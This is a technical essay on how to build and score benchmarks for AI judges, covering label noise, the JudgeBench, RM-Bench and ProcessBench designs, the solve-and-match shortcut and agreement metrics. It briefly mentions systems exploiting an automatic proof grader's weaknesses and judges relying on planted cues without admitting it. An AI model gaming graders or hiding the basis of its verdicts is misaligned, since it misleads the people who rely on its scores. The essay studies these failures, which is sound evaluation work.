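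Crowd votes are a poor source of verdicts on hard factual questions. Most voters can't tell which response is right, so they choose by other qualities, such as fluency. Suppose 10% of voters know the answer, and the rest split 60 to 40 in favor of a wrong but more fluent response. The right response gets 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 46% of the votes and loses. Collecting more votes only makes that result more certain, because a larger crowd averages out random errors but not a shared bias.

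If human annotators are biased, a judge with the same bias would still get a high score, so Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that, for some tasks, researchers may need to validate the annotators too.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

People can also disagree because the instructions allow more than one reading. Whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may depend on what "toxic" covers, and the same rater may find both verdicts reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). Many rating tasks force raters to pick one verdict. The alternative is to ask them for every verdict that could reasonably apply, which the paper calls a response set.

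Forcing raters to choose one verdict hides whether they also found another reasonable. Suppose that 50% of raters find only "toxic" reasonable, 20% find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable and pick one at random. About 65% of the forced choices will be "toxic", the same as if 65% of raters found only "toxic" reasonable and 35% found only "not toxic" reasonable. But 80% of raters find "toxic" reasonable in the first case, compared with 65% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the set of verdicts raters find reasonable can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions fully specify what to choose when several verdicts apply.

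Forcing raters to choose one verdict can lead a builder to select the wrong judge, because people and models may settle the same ambiguity differently. If people call a borderline comment "not toxic" and the judge calls it "toxic", they count as disagreeing even if both consider either verdict reasonable. On one toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets, which include every verdict a rater considers reasonable, but second from last by forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by forced choices, though it was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that builders who relied on forced choices would select judges that performed up to 31% worse.

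An easy remedy for yes-or-no questions is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The judge's users can then decide how to handle those items. A content moderator, for instance, may want to remove every comment that is toxic under some reasonable reading.

### A stronger model as oracle

A strong model, called the oracle, can label thousands of items, including those with no checkable answer, for far less than experts would charge. However, evaluators then score higher the more closely their verdicts match the oracle's.

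Suppose the oracle is right on 90% of two-way items. Judge A is also right on 90%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the oracle's. The two agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so judge A scores 82%. Judge B makes all of the oracle's mistakes and a few of its own, and is right on 88%. It disagrees with the oracle on only 2% of the items, so it scores 98%, 16 points higher than judge A, even though it is less accurate. A milder form of this effect may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked much higher on AlignEval under its successor's labels than under GPT-4o's.

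Oracles can also be wrong even when they have more information than the evaluators. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro reference solutions and grading guidelines and used it to grade proofs by 14 models. On the harder problems, its average marks for the models had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts' average marks. But it sometimes missed high-level logical errors in individual proofs or graded correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. Luong and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside human graders, not instead of them.

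Builders who use an oracle should have experts check a sample of its labels on the responses in their own dataset. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) uses the same proof benchmark and cautions that its automatic grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. The researchers had IMO medallists, competition problem writers and mathematicians grade one full run for each of two models without seeing the automatic marks, and the experts' marks were highly consistent with the grader's. The researchers suggest treating any divergence between the grader and people as a possible sign that a system is exploiting the grader's weaknesses.

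### Labels across cultures and languages

Models can also propose labels for people to accept or reject. *JuICE* (2026) applies this method to cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice. The responses concern the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, and are in English or the country's main language. In one response, the scent of jasmine in Indonesia is a sign of peace, though many Indonesian readers would associate it with spirits and death. A fact check could easily miss this kind of error.

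Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently highlighted errors in each response. Native speakers then reviewed the highlighted passages, and an error stayed in the dataset only if all of its human reviewers accepted it. This left 7,470 errors.

A second annotator confirmed 64% of the errors another person had found in the American responses and 87% of those in the Bengali ones. Confirmation rates were higher for errors found by the models, at 84–93%, perhaps because the models mostly found more obvious mistakes. These rates probably overstate how often two people would find the same error independently, because reviewers saw the proposed error and its explanation.

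The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of only 0.51. Missing cultural context was the hardest kind of error to find, and even the six strongest judges caught just 19–31% of such cases. Because models helped with the labelling, the test may have been easier for similar judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of all the errors in the dataset but 46% of those that people had found.

False alarms are harder to interpret, because the strict acceptance rule leaves out errors the reviewers disagreed on. A judge that flags one of these errors loses points even if many local readers would agree with it. The annotator pool was also narrow, and 13 of the 14 annotators from Bangladesh were men.

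*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences in seven languages, including Urdu, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each of 2,205 pairs of responses, an annotator chose the better one or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason each time. At 12 minutes per pair and $25 an hour, the labels cost about $5 per pair, or about $11,000 for the whole dataset before review. In 10.2% of the pairs, the annotator preferred different responses on different criteria, which a single overall label would not show.

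One person labelled each pair and another reviewed the work, so Mikhailov and colleagues can't measure agreement between annotators. This matters because annotators seem to have used ties very differently, calling 2.5% of the Hindi pairs a tie on naturalness but 95.1% of the French pairs. The difference probably has more to do with how a few people understood the task than with the responses. No judge beat a baseline that always gives the most common label on French naturalness, but this is only weak evidence that the judges can't recognise natural French.

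Averaged over all languages and criteria, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the human labels, while the same kind of baseline matched 66.0%.

### How label noise changes the score

Suppose that a share e of two-way labels is wrong at random, and that an evaluator is truly right on a share a of the items. Its verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

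a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 95%. An evaluator that is truly 90% accurate scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but their order stays the same. A builder who knows the label error rate, e, can recover the true accuracy as (score − e)/(1 − 2e).

On a large dataset with this much noise, a score well above 95% is suspicious. The evaluator must be reproducing some of the wrong labels, perhaps because it saw them in training or makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

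A noise level of 5% is realistic even for expert labels. If two graders each err independently at rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the items. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* cites 90.4% agreement for maths competitions with two-way marking, which implies that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time. The true rate may be higher, since this calculation ignores any tendency of the graders to make the same mistakes.

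### Auditing the labels

A sound audit starts with two annotators who label every item without seeing each other's verdicts or any model's. If a builder can't have every item labeled twice, a second person can label a random sample. With a sample of 200 items, a disagreement rate of about 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

A third expert then reads both annotators' reasons and settles any disagreements, much as a supervisor did for MR-GSM8K. Suppose each of the three errs independently on 5% of the items. The first two will agree on a wrong label for 0.25% of the items and disagree on 9.5%, and the third will settle 5% of those disagreements wrongly, for a final error rate of about 0.7%. In practice the rate will be higher, because people tend to err on the same hard items. If the third expert finds both verdicts defensible, the dataset should record both or leave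 the item out.

The next step is to run several strong evaluators, preferably from different developers, and review the items where they all disagree with the label. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the evaluators are all right on 80% of the items and all wrong on 4%, whether or not the label is correct. They will all disagree with 40 of the 50 wrong labels and 38 of the 950 correct ones. An expert who reviews those 78 items could correct four-fifths of the label errors.

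A person has to make these decisions, because evaluators can share a bias. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges agreed with one another more than with the annotators (κ of 0.46 against 0.28), and they unanimously rejected the human label in 8.9% of comparisons. In most of these cases, the judges preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie. Some of the labels may be wrong, but the judges also chose ties far less often than people did overall. If a builder adopted the judges' verdicts, the dataset would have the same weakness as one labelled by an oracle. The reviewer should therefore see both verdicts without knowing which came from the models.

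Even a careful review of this kind favours the evaluators that took part in it, because it corrects the wrong labels that lowered their scores but not those they agreed with. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the items on which the evaluators agree with the label, to estimate how many wrong labels remain.

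## Choosing responses that test judging and not only solving

A dataset with correct labels can still be a poor test of evaluators. If one response in every pair is obviously bad, even a weak evaluator will pick the other. And if the pairs are hard only because the questions are hard, the test may mostly measure which evaluators can answer the questions.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from questions with known answers that strong models often get wrong. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, the reasoning and maths problems from LiveBench, and the programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

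The researchers sampled several responses to each question from one strong model, GPT-4o, and graded them against the known answer or the unit tests. They discarded every question on which GPT-4o was always right or always wrong, then paired one right response with one wrong response for each remaining question. For the knowledge items, they started with 1,400 questions and five responses to each. 347 questions had both right and wrong responses, and the researchers kept 154 pairs, 11 from each of 14 subjects.

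Before forming pairs, the researchers removed responses that the automatic grader might have marked wrong only because of their format. The knowledge prompt told the model to repeat its final letter five times, and one response that correctly chose option I ended with "IIIIi". The grader required five identical capitals, so it marked the response wrong. If this response had entered a pair as the "incorrect" one, a judge would have had to choose between two right answers, with a formatting slip as the only clue. GPT-4o-mini therefore graded each response again with the correct answer in its prompt, and the researchers dropped any response on which the two grades differed. The grades agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's knowledge responses. The whole process left 350 pairs.

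Taking both responses from the same generator removes several clues unrelated to correctness. If a strong model wrote the right responses and a weak one wrote the wrong ones, a judge could choose by writing style. A judge that favors its own writing also gets no help from that bias, because it wrote either both responses or neither. Length doesn't help on average either, since right responses average 562 tokens (word fragments) and wrong ones 561.

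### What a single generator costs

The drawback is that the pairs are unusually hard for GPT-4o, which wrote them, because the researchers removed the questions it always got right but did not do the same for Claude.

To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues made a second set of 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, where it was the best judge. Claude's pairs seem harder in general, since GPT-4o did slightly worse on them even though it hadn't generated them. They also contain a larger share of knowledge questions, so Claude's 19.5-point drop isn't entirely due to judging its own pairs.

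Changing which model generated the responses reversed the ranking. Claude leads GPT-4o by 8 points on one set and trails it by 9 on the other, and both average about 55% when the sets are weighted equally. Claude's lead on the original JudgeBench is therefore poor evidence that it was the better judge.

A builder can avoid this problem by generating the responses with a model that won't be tested as a judge. If every strong model will be tested, the builder can use several generators, still taking both responses in a pair from the same one, and compare any two judges only on pairs that neither of them wrote.

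### Scores since 2024

Scores on JudgeBench have risen further since OpenAI's o3-mini reached 81%. In October 2026, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reported 87.4% for Qwen3-Nemotron-235B GenRM, a large reward model that writes out its reasoning. This test used a smaller subset of the pairs and capped the length of generated text, so the score isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

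Small evaluators have improved too. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 73.0% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Some of its category scores count half a pair as correct, so the scoring was probably more lenient than the original two-order rule.

Both o3-mini and this small model did worst on the knowledge questions, scoring 68% and 63%. Extended reasoning can help a judge work through a puzzle or a program, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. The knowledge scores may therefore depend more on what a judge knows than on how well it checks a response.

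### Solving the question and matching the answer

Tan and colleagues chose questions that a model can't answer consistently, assuming that the model would also struggle to tell its right responses from its wrong ones. This makes the pairs hard to judge, but an evaluator can still ignore the reasoning in both responses, solve the question itself, and pick the response whose final answer matches its own.

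As an illustration, suppose an evaluator solves 60% of the questions. On these it always picks the right response. When its own answer is wrong, 30% of the time it coincides with the answer in the wrong response, and the evaluator picks that one. The other 70% of its wrong answers match neither response, so it guesses. Its score is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.74.

The evaluator gets 74% without any judging skill beyond comparing final answers. More generally, if it solves a share s of the questions and a share c of its wrong answers match the wrong response, it scores s + (1 − s)(1 − c)/2. With c still at 30%, an evaluator that solves about 81% of the questions would reach 87.4%, the latest score on JudgeBench. The Nemotron model's score is therefore consistent with this method, though the model may work differently.

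Swapping the order of the responses doesn't expose the shortcut, because the evaluator's own answer stays the same. The usual checks for superficial clues don't expose it either. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that relies on the similarity between numerical representations of texts. The judge scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, no better than chance, so this kind of surface similarity doesn't reveal the answer. But this result isn't evidence against a shortcut that requires solving the question.

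The shortcut is harder to use on programs, which have no short final answer to match. This may partly explain why the four models in JudgeBench's solver comparison judged code worse than they wrote it.

Someone who only needs to know which final answer is right may not care whether the evaluator checked the reasoning or just solved the problem itself and compared answers. The difference matters when the reasoning has to be sound, as in a proof, or when the generator can solve problems that the evaluator can't.

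### Questions that every evaluator can answer

One remedy is to use easy tasks with misleading responses. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does this with LLMBar, a dataset of 419 response pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Suppose a user asks for three questions to discuss about a poem. An elegant essay on the poem may read better than a plain list of questions, but only the list follows the instruction. Any modern model could write the list, so an evaluator that picks the essay has made a judging error.

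A hundred of the pairs, the "natural" set, come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers edited or discarded pairs in which neither response was objectively better. They designed the other 319, the "adversarial" set, to mislead evaluators. For the largest group of these, they took an instruction and looked up a similar but clearly different one. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger source, usually a better model, answered the other. The second response is more polished but answers the wrong instruction.

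The researchers then filtered most of the adversarial candidates. Four evaluators based on ChatGPT judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts who hadn't written the items labelled a sample of 80 pairs and agreed on 94% of them.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was 93.5% accurate on LLMBar's natural set and 73.1% on its adversarial set. Adding a few general rules to the prompt, such as prioritizing honest execution of the instruction, raised the adversarial score to 80.8%, and the best prompt reached 82.8%. The general rules contain nothing that would help GPT-4 carry out the instructions itself, so the gain from adding them is good evidence that LLMBar measures something besides solving. Evaluators based on ChatGPT did no better than chance on the adversarial set, partly because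 the filter had kept the pairs they got wrong.

These results come from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to how hard LLMBar is for current evaluators. LLMBar also covers only one kind of mistake, so an evaluator that is good at spotting off-topic answers may still miss a false step in a proof.

### Right answers with faulty steps

Solve-and-match fails when a response reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 worked maths solutions from twelve open models. For each one, an evaluator has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. One problem is to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the correct identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ). Knowing that the answer is 152 is enough to reject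 the solution, but not to find the wrong step.

The researchers balanced the dataset so that half of the solutions had the right final answer. Many of these still contained errors, especially on harder problems.

| Source of the problems | Level | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

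Of the 1,700 solutions with right answers, 521 have a faulty step. An evaluator that only compares answers will approve all 521. Only seven of these come from the easy problems, so a test builder who wants many such solutions should start from hard problems.

Labels like these take a lot of expert time. At least three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. The errors that remain are therefore probably clearer than typical model errors.

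ProcessBench scores an evaluator by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. ProcessBench calls this score F1, but it differs from the usual F1. An evaluator that approves everything scores 0. Across the four sources, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 and GPT-4o averaged 61.9.

Two other results suggest that the dataset measures more than the ability to solve problems. The maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 45.5, below the general Qwen2.5-72B at 61.2. The verifier Math-Shepherd scored only 31.5, while one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels for each step scored 56.5. Math-Shepherd's training labels rate a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer, so a faulty step can get a high rating if it happens to lead there. The two verifiers also have different base models, so the labels may not explain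 the whole gap.

o1-mini already scored near 88 on ProcessBench in 2024, so the benchmark probably leaves little room to distinguish the best current reasoning models. Hard2Verify is a harder test of the same skill, with solutions from much stronger generators.

### Small errors set against style

Another approach is to keep the content of a pair of responses fixed and vary the presentation. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The right response says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored them almost equally, at 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66.

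RM-Bench has over 1,300 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in "easy" pairs, the styles match in "normal" pairs, and the wrong response is more elaborate in "hard" pairs. An evaluator that always chose the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs.

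The table shows the accuracy of three models from 2023 and 2024, in percent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

Skywork's model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did slightly worse than guessing on the hard pairs. SOLAR and Tulu had almost the same average and normal scores, so a team that looked only at the averages would miss that Tulu favours elaborate responses, while SOLAR does better when the right response is the plainer one.

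On RM-Bench, an evaluator can still solve a maths problem and pick the response with the matching answer. But the easy, normal and hard pairs come from the same questions and have much the same content, so a lack of solving ability is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy from the normal to the hard pairs. This makes the drop more informative about judging than the average score. The short versions of the responses are a possible exception, because GPT-4o wrote them as summaries and may have left out steps that the evaluator needed.

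Recent evaluators do much better. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports 87.3% overall and 77.4% on the hard pairs for the Nemotron model, so the hard pairs are still clearly harder for it than the rest. Part of the improvement may come from the change of format, because the Nemotron model compared the two responses side by side, whereas the reward models in the table scored each response alone.

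### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An evaluator can also pick the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points, and the other lectures about the amygdala. An evaluator that prefers the first because of its bullet points gives the correct verdict, but it would probably choose the lecture if the lecture had the bullet points instead.

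Lai and colleagues measured how often this happens on three datasets of paired responses. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each correct verdict, then checked whether a judge's explanation named the same decisive difference. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, Qwen3-14B and the specialised judge RRM-32B were almost equally accurate, at 74.1% and 74.7%. But 40% of Qwen's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM's had explanations that didn't match the reference. The figure was 12% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 6% for Gemini 3 Pro itself. Gemini's figure is probably too low, since it wrote the references and graded the explanations.

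The study also tested whether training could fix the problem. When Qwen3-14B received a reward for every correct verdict, its accuracy rose by about a point, but the share of its correct verdicts with mismatched explanations rose from 40% to 47%. When it received the reward only if its explanation matched too, that share fell to 29%, and accuracy was slightly higher than under the first reward. A test that scores only verdicts would have missed most of the difference between the two trained versions.

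A good explanation does not prove that the evaluator used it to decide. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) planted superficial cues in judging tasks and found that judges often relied on them without acknowledging it. Changing a cue and checking whether the verdict changes, as RM-Bench does with style, therefore gives stronger evidence of how an evaluator decides than reading its explanation.

### Supplying the answer and splitting the score

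A builder can also control for solving ability without writing new items by running the same items with and without a reference answer. Suppose two evaluators both score 75% without the reference, but with it the first scores 95% and the second 78%. The first evaluator's errors came mostly from not knowing the answers. The second has some other weakness that better solving ability would do little to fix.

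This comparison works only if the reference alone doesn't determine the verdict. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B received the expected answer and decided whether each response agreed with it. It matched human decisions on 99 of 100 responses. This is a sensible way to grade short answers, but the result shows only that the model can compare two answers. A reference would turn most of the test on JudgeBench pairs into the same easy comparison, whereas an evaluator judging solutions with right answers and faulty steps would still have to find the error.

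The other control is to have each evaluator try to solve the questions several times, in separate calls that don't show the responses, and then to report its judging accuracy separately for the questions it solved and those it didn't.

Splitting an evaluator's accuracy by whether it solved the question can reveal the solve-and-match shortcut. The evaluator in the earlier illustration that uses this shortcut is right on 100% of the questions it solves and 35% of the rest, for 74% overall. An evaluator that reads the responses carefully could also reach 74%, with 80% on the questions it solves and 65% on the rest.

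### Is a test without solving realistic?

A reasonable objection is that evaluators in use also have to know the answer. A judge that checks medical advice without a reference needs medical knowledge, and a test that removed this need could give a high score to a judge that reads carefully but knows no medicine. Zheng and colleagues found that the human annotators for ProcessBench, too, hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, even though they only had to find errors, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

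The objection is right about tests that contain only easy questions. If an evaluator will work without references, at least part of the test should be as hard as the questions it will face in use, and its accuracy on that part should count. But this is a reason to measure solving separately instead of combining it with judging in a single score, because the share of questions an evaluator can solve may be very different in use than in the test.

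The table continues the illustration, assuming that both evaluators solve the same share of questions and that their accuracy on solved and unsolved questions stays the same.

| Share of questions solved | Solve-and-match evaluator | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| 60% (the test) | 74% | 74% |
| 30% | 54.5% | 69.5% |

Both evaluators score 74% on the test, but the matcher is much better on easy questions and much worse on hard ones. A team that knows only the overall score can't tell which to choose. With the split scores, the team can estimate how many of its own questions each evaluator solves and calculate each one's expected accuracy.

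The split also helps a team decide what to fix. If most errors fall on unsolved questions, it can supply references or choose a stronger solver. If many fall on solved questions, changing the prompt or training the model to judge is more likely to help.

### Natural and planted errors

Wrong responses can contain natural errors, which a generator made by itself, or errors that someone planted. ProcessBench and JudgeBench use only natural errors, while RM-Bench uses both. For RM-Bench's maths and code sections, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o's responses until they had a right and a wrong one. For chat, where wrong answers are harder to identify automatically, they used a prompt with many examples to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct responses. People then checked that each original was right and each altered version was wrong.

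Planting an error lets the builder keep everything else the same and know where the error is. But subtle errors are hard to write. When Zeng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for responses that looked good but were unhelpful or wrong, most of the results were either correct or obviously bad. Only 47 of LLMBar's pairs come from this method, and the researchers warn that evaluators based on GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on them.

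Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always caught the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted, but often missed them when the two responses also differed in other ways. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will catch the errors a real generator makes. It makes sense to use planted errors to find out what misleads an evaluator and natural ones to estimate how often it is wrong.

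### Contamination and renewal

Public datasets get easier when models train on them. An evaluator may have trained on the original questions and answers, which helps it solve the questions and match responses to the answers, or on the judging items themselves. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination in the reasoning part of RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models. The best model scored up to 97% on that part, and developers often train reward models on a dataset that supplied some of its items.

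One strength of JudgeBench's method is that the benchmark can be updated. LiveBench publishes new questions every month, and a builder can repeat the same steps on them, using a newer model to generate the responses. The benchmark then contains a current model's mistakes instead of GPT-4o's, and these are often harder to catch.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, kept the questions and changed only the wrong responses. For each of the 620 pairs in the GPT-4o and Claude sets, they had a model rewrite the wrong response in ten ways, each designed to exploit a known bias of judges, such as a preference for novel information. They kept the 1,341 rewritten pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 pairs in which the two responses had equivalent answers. The remaining 1,178 form JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of them, and the best of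 five models, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was wrong on 20.4%.

These error rates don't show how often the biases mislead judges in general, because one strong model had already misjudged every pair in the set. The rewriting also leaves the questions unchanged, so a model that has memorised their answers keeps that advantage.

Selecting the pairs that a judge gets wrong also selects labelling mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the candidate pairs are mislabelled and that the filtering judge is truly right on 90% of all pairs. The judge disagrees with the label on 9.8% of the candidates because the judge is wrong and on 1.8% because the label is wrong, so more than 15% of the pairs that pass the filter are mislabelled. The reviewers removed 163 pairs, or 12% of the filtered set, so a human check after the filter is essential.

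In the same study, a model compared the final answers in 610 pairs from the original JudgeBench and flagged 40 (6.6%) as having the same answer in both responses. Some of these may be false alarms, for instance when two programs look equivalent but behave differently in the tests. If all 40 are real, even a perfect judge would have to guess on them and would average about 97%. The best evaluators now score near 87%, so such defects could account for a noticeable part of their remaining errors, and a builder who reuses the pairs should check them first.

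Every renewal also changes the difficulty of the test, so an evaluator that scores 80% on this year's version isn't necessarily worse than one that scored 85% on last year's. To keep the results comparable, the builder can run a few older evaluators on the new version.

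## Scoring an evaluator

If 90% of the responses in a dataset are correct, an evaluator that accepts everything is 90% accurate. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what share of the responses is correct.

If 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, an evaluator that accepts them all has an accuracy of 0.90. A second evaluator accepts 810 of the correct responses and rejects 80 of the 100 incorrect ones, so its true positive rate is 0.9 and its true negative rate is 0.8. The second is more useful, but its accuracy is slightly lower, at 0.89.

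| Measure | Accepts everything | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| F1 for accepting correct responses | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for rejecting incorrect responses | 0 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's κ | 0 | 0.53 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.56 |

Balanced accuracy, as before, is (TPR + TNR)/2. Cohen's κ compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

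κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

We compute p_e by multiplying the evaluator's share of each verdict by that verdict's share among the labels, then adding the products. The first evaluator accepts all responses, 90% of which are correct, so p_e is 0.9 and κ is 0. The second accepts 83%, so p_e is 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.764, and κ is 0.126/0.236 = 0.53.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, the verdict and the label. With TP and TN for the correct responses accepted and the incorrect ones rejected, and FP and FN for the incorrect ones accepted and the correct ones rejected, it is

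MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

For an evaluator that accepts everything, this is 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The formula leaves out TN, so an evaluator gets no credit for rejecting incorrect responses. This makes F1 misleading when "correct" is both the positive class and the more common one, as in the second row of the table. Making "incorrect" the positive class gives a very different score.

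Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend MCC because it is high only when an evaluator does well in all four categories of the confusion matrix. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare models. Their argument is based on Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1 and rises and falls with balanced accuracy. If a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for both models, the difference it measures between their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J.

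Kappa and MCC also depend on the share of responses that are correct. The second evaluator's κ is 0.70 when half the responses are correct, 0.53 when 90% are and 0.12 when 99% are, though its two rates stay the same. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives to κ. One is Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement than κ does when one verdict dominates.

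A skewed mix of verdicts doesn't explain every low κ, though. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a κ of 0.47 between two clinicians and attributes the low value partly to one verdict being very common. But their AC1 was only 0.50, so the skew explains little, and the clinicians really did disagree a lot.

Balanced accuracy can also hide a high share of mistaken rejections. The second evaluator has a balanced accuracy of 85%, yet more than half of the responses it rejects (90 of 170) are correct. The safest report gives both rates and the share of responses that are correct, because a reader can calculate all the other measures from those three numbers.

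### Why kappa can be 40 points below raw agreement

*Reliability without Validity* compared κ with raw agreement for 21 judges, using about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. On MT-Bench, every judge's κ was 33 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement (counting a κ of 0.50 as 50 points). The study concludes that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell responses apart.

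Much of this gap follows from the definition of κ. Subtracting κ from p_o gives

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e).

When two verdicts are equally common, p_e is 0.5 and the gap equals the share of disagreements. Average raw agreement was 79% on JudgeBench and 91% on RewardBench, so the formula gives average gaps of 21 and 9 points, close to the published 24 and 10. On these two benchmarks, the gap therefore adds almost no information about the judges beyond their raw agreement.

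On MT-Bench, average raw agreement was 83%, so the formula predicts a gap of 17 points, but the average gap was 39. The study attributes this to MT-Bench's three verdicts (A, B or tie), which put chance agreement near one third. That can't be the reason, because lower chance agreement makes the gap smaller. With p_e at one third, a judge with 85% agreement would have a κ of 0.78, but the study gives about 0.48.

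Ties are the more likely explanation for the gap. The study's raw agreement excludes every item that people called a tie, while its κ apparently includes them. In the original MT-Bench experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. If chance agreement is one third, 66% agreement gives a κ of 0.49, close to the published values. Of the 36-point drop from 0.85 to 0.49, 19 points come from including ties and 17 from κ's correction for chance. So the correction accounts for a little under half of the gap on MT-Bench, and most of the rest probably comes from computing raw agreement and κ on different items.

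The same calculation gives a κ of roughly 0.45 for two people on MT-Bench, who agreed 63% of the time with ties included. The 21 judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, which is about what people achieve with one another, even if the values look mediocre.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, mentions a judge with 0.80 raw agreement and a κ of 0.59, and suggests that a dominant rating category can cause such a gap. But these figures imply chance agreement of 51%, which is about what a scale with only two ratings would produce if both were equally common.

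### Judging each pair in both orders

Pairwise judges are prone to position bias, which means they prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time. Claude v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time. Part of Claude's bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A", since renaming the assistants raised its consistency from 24% to 56%. The test was deliberately hard, with answers so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart.

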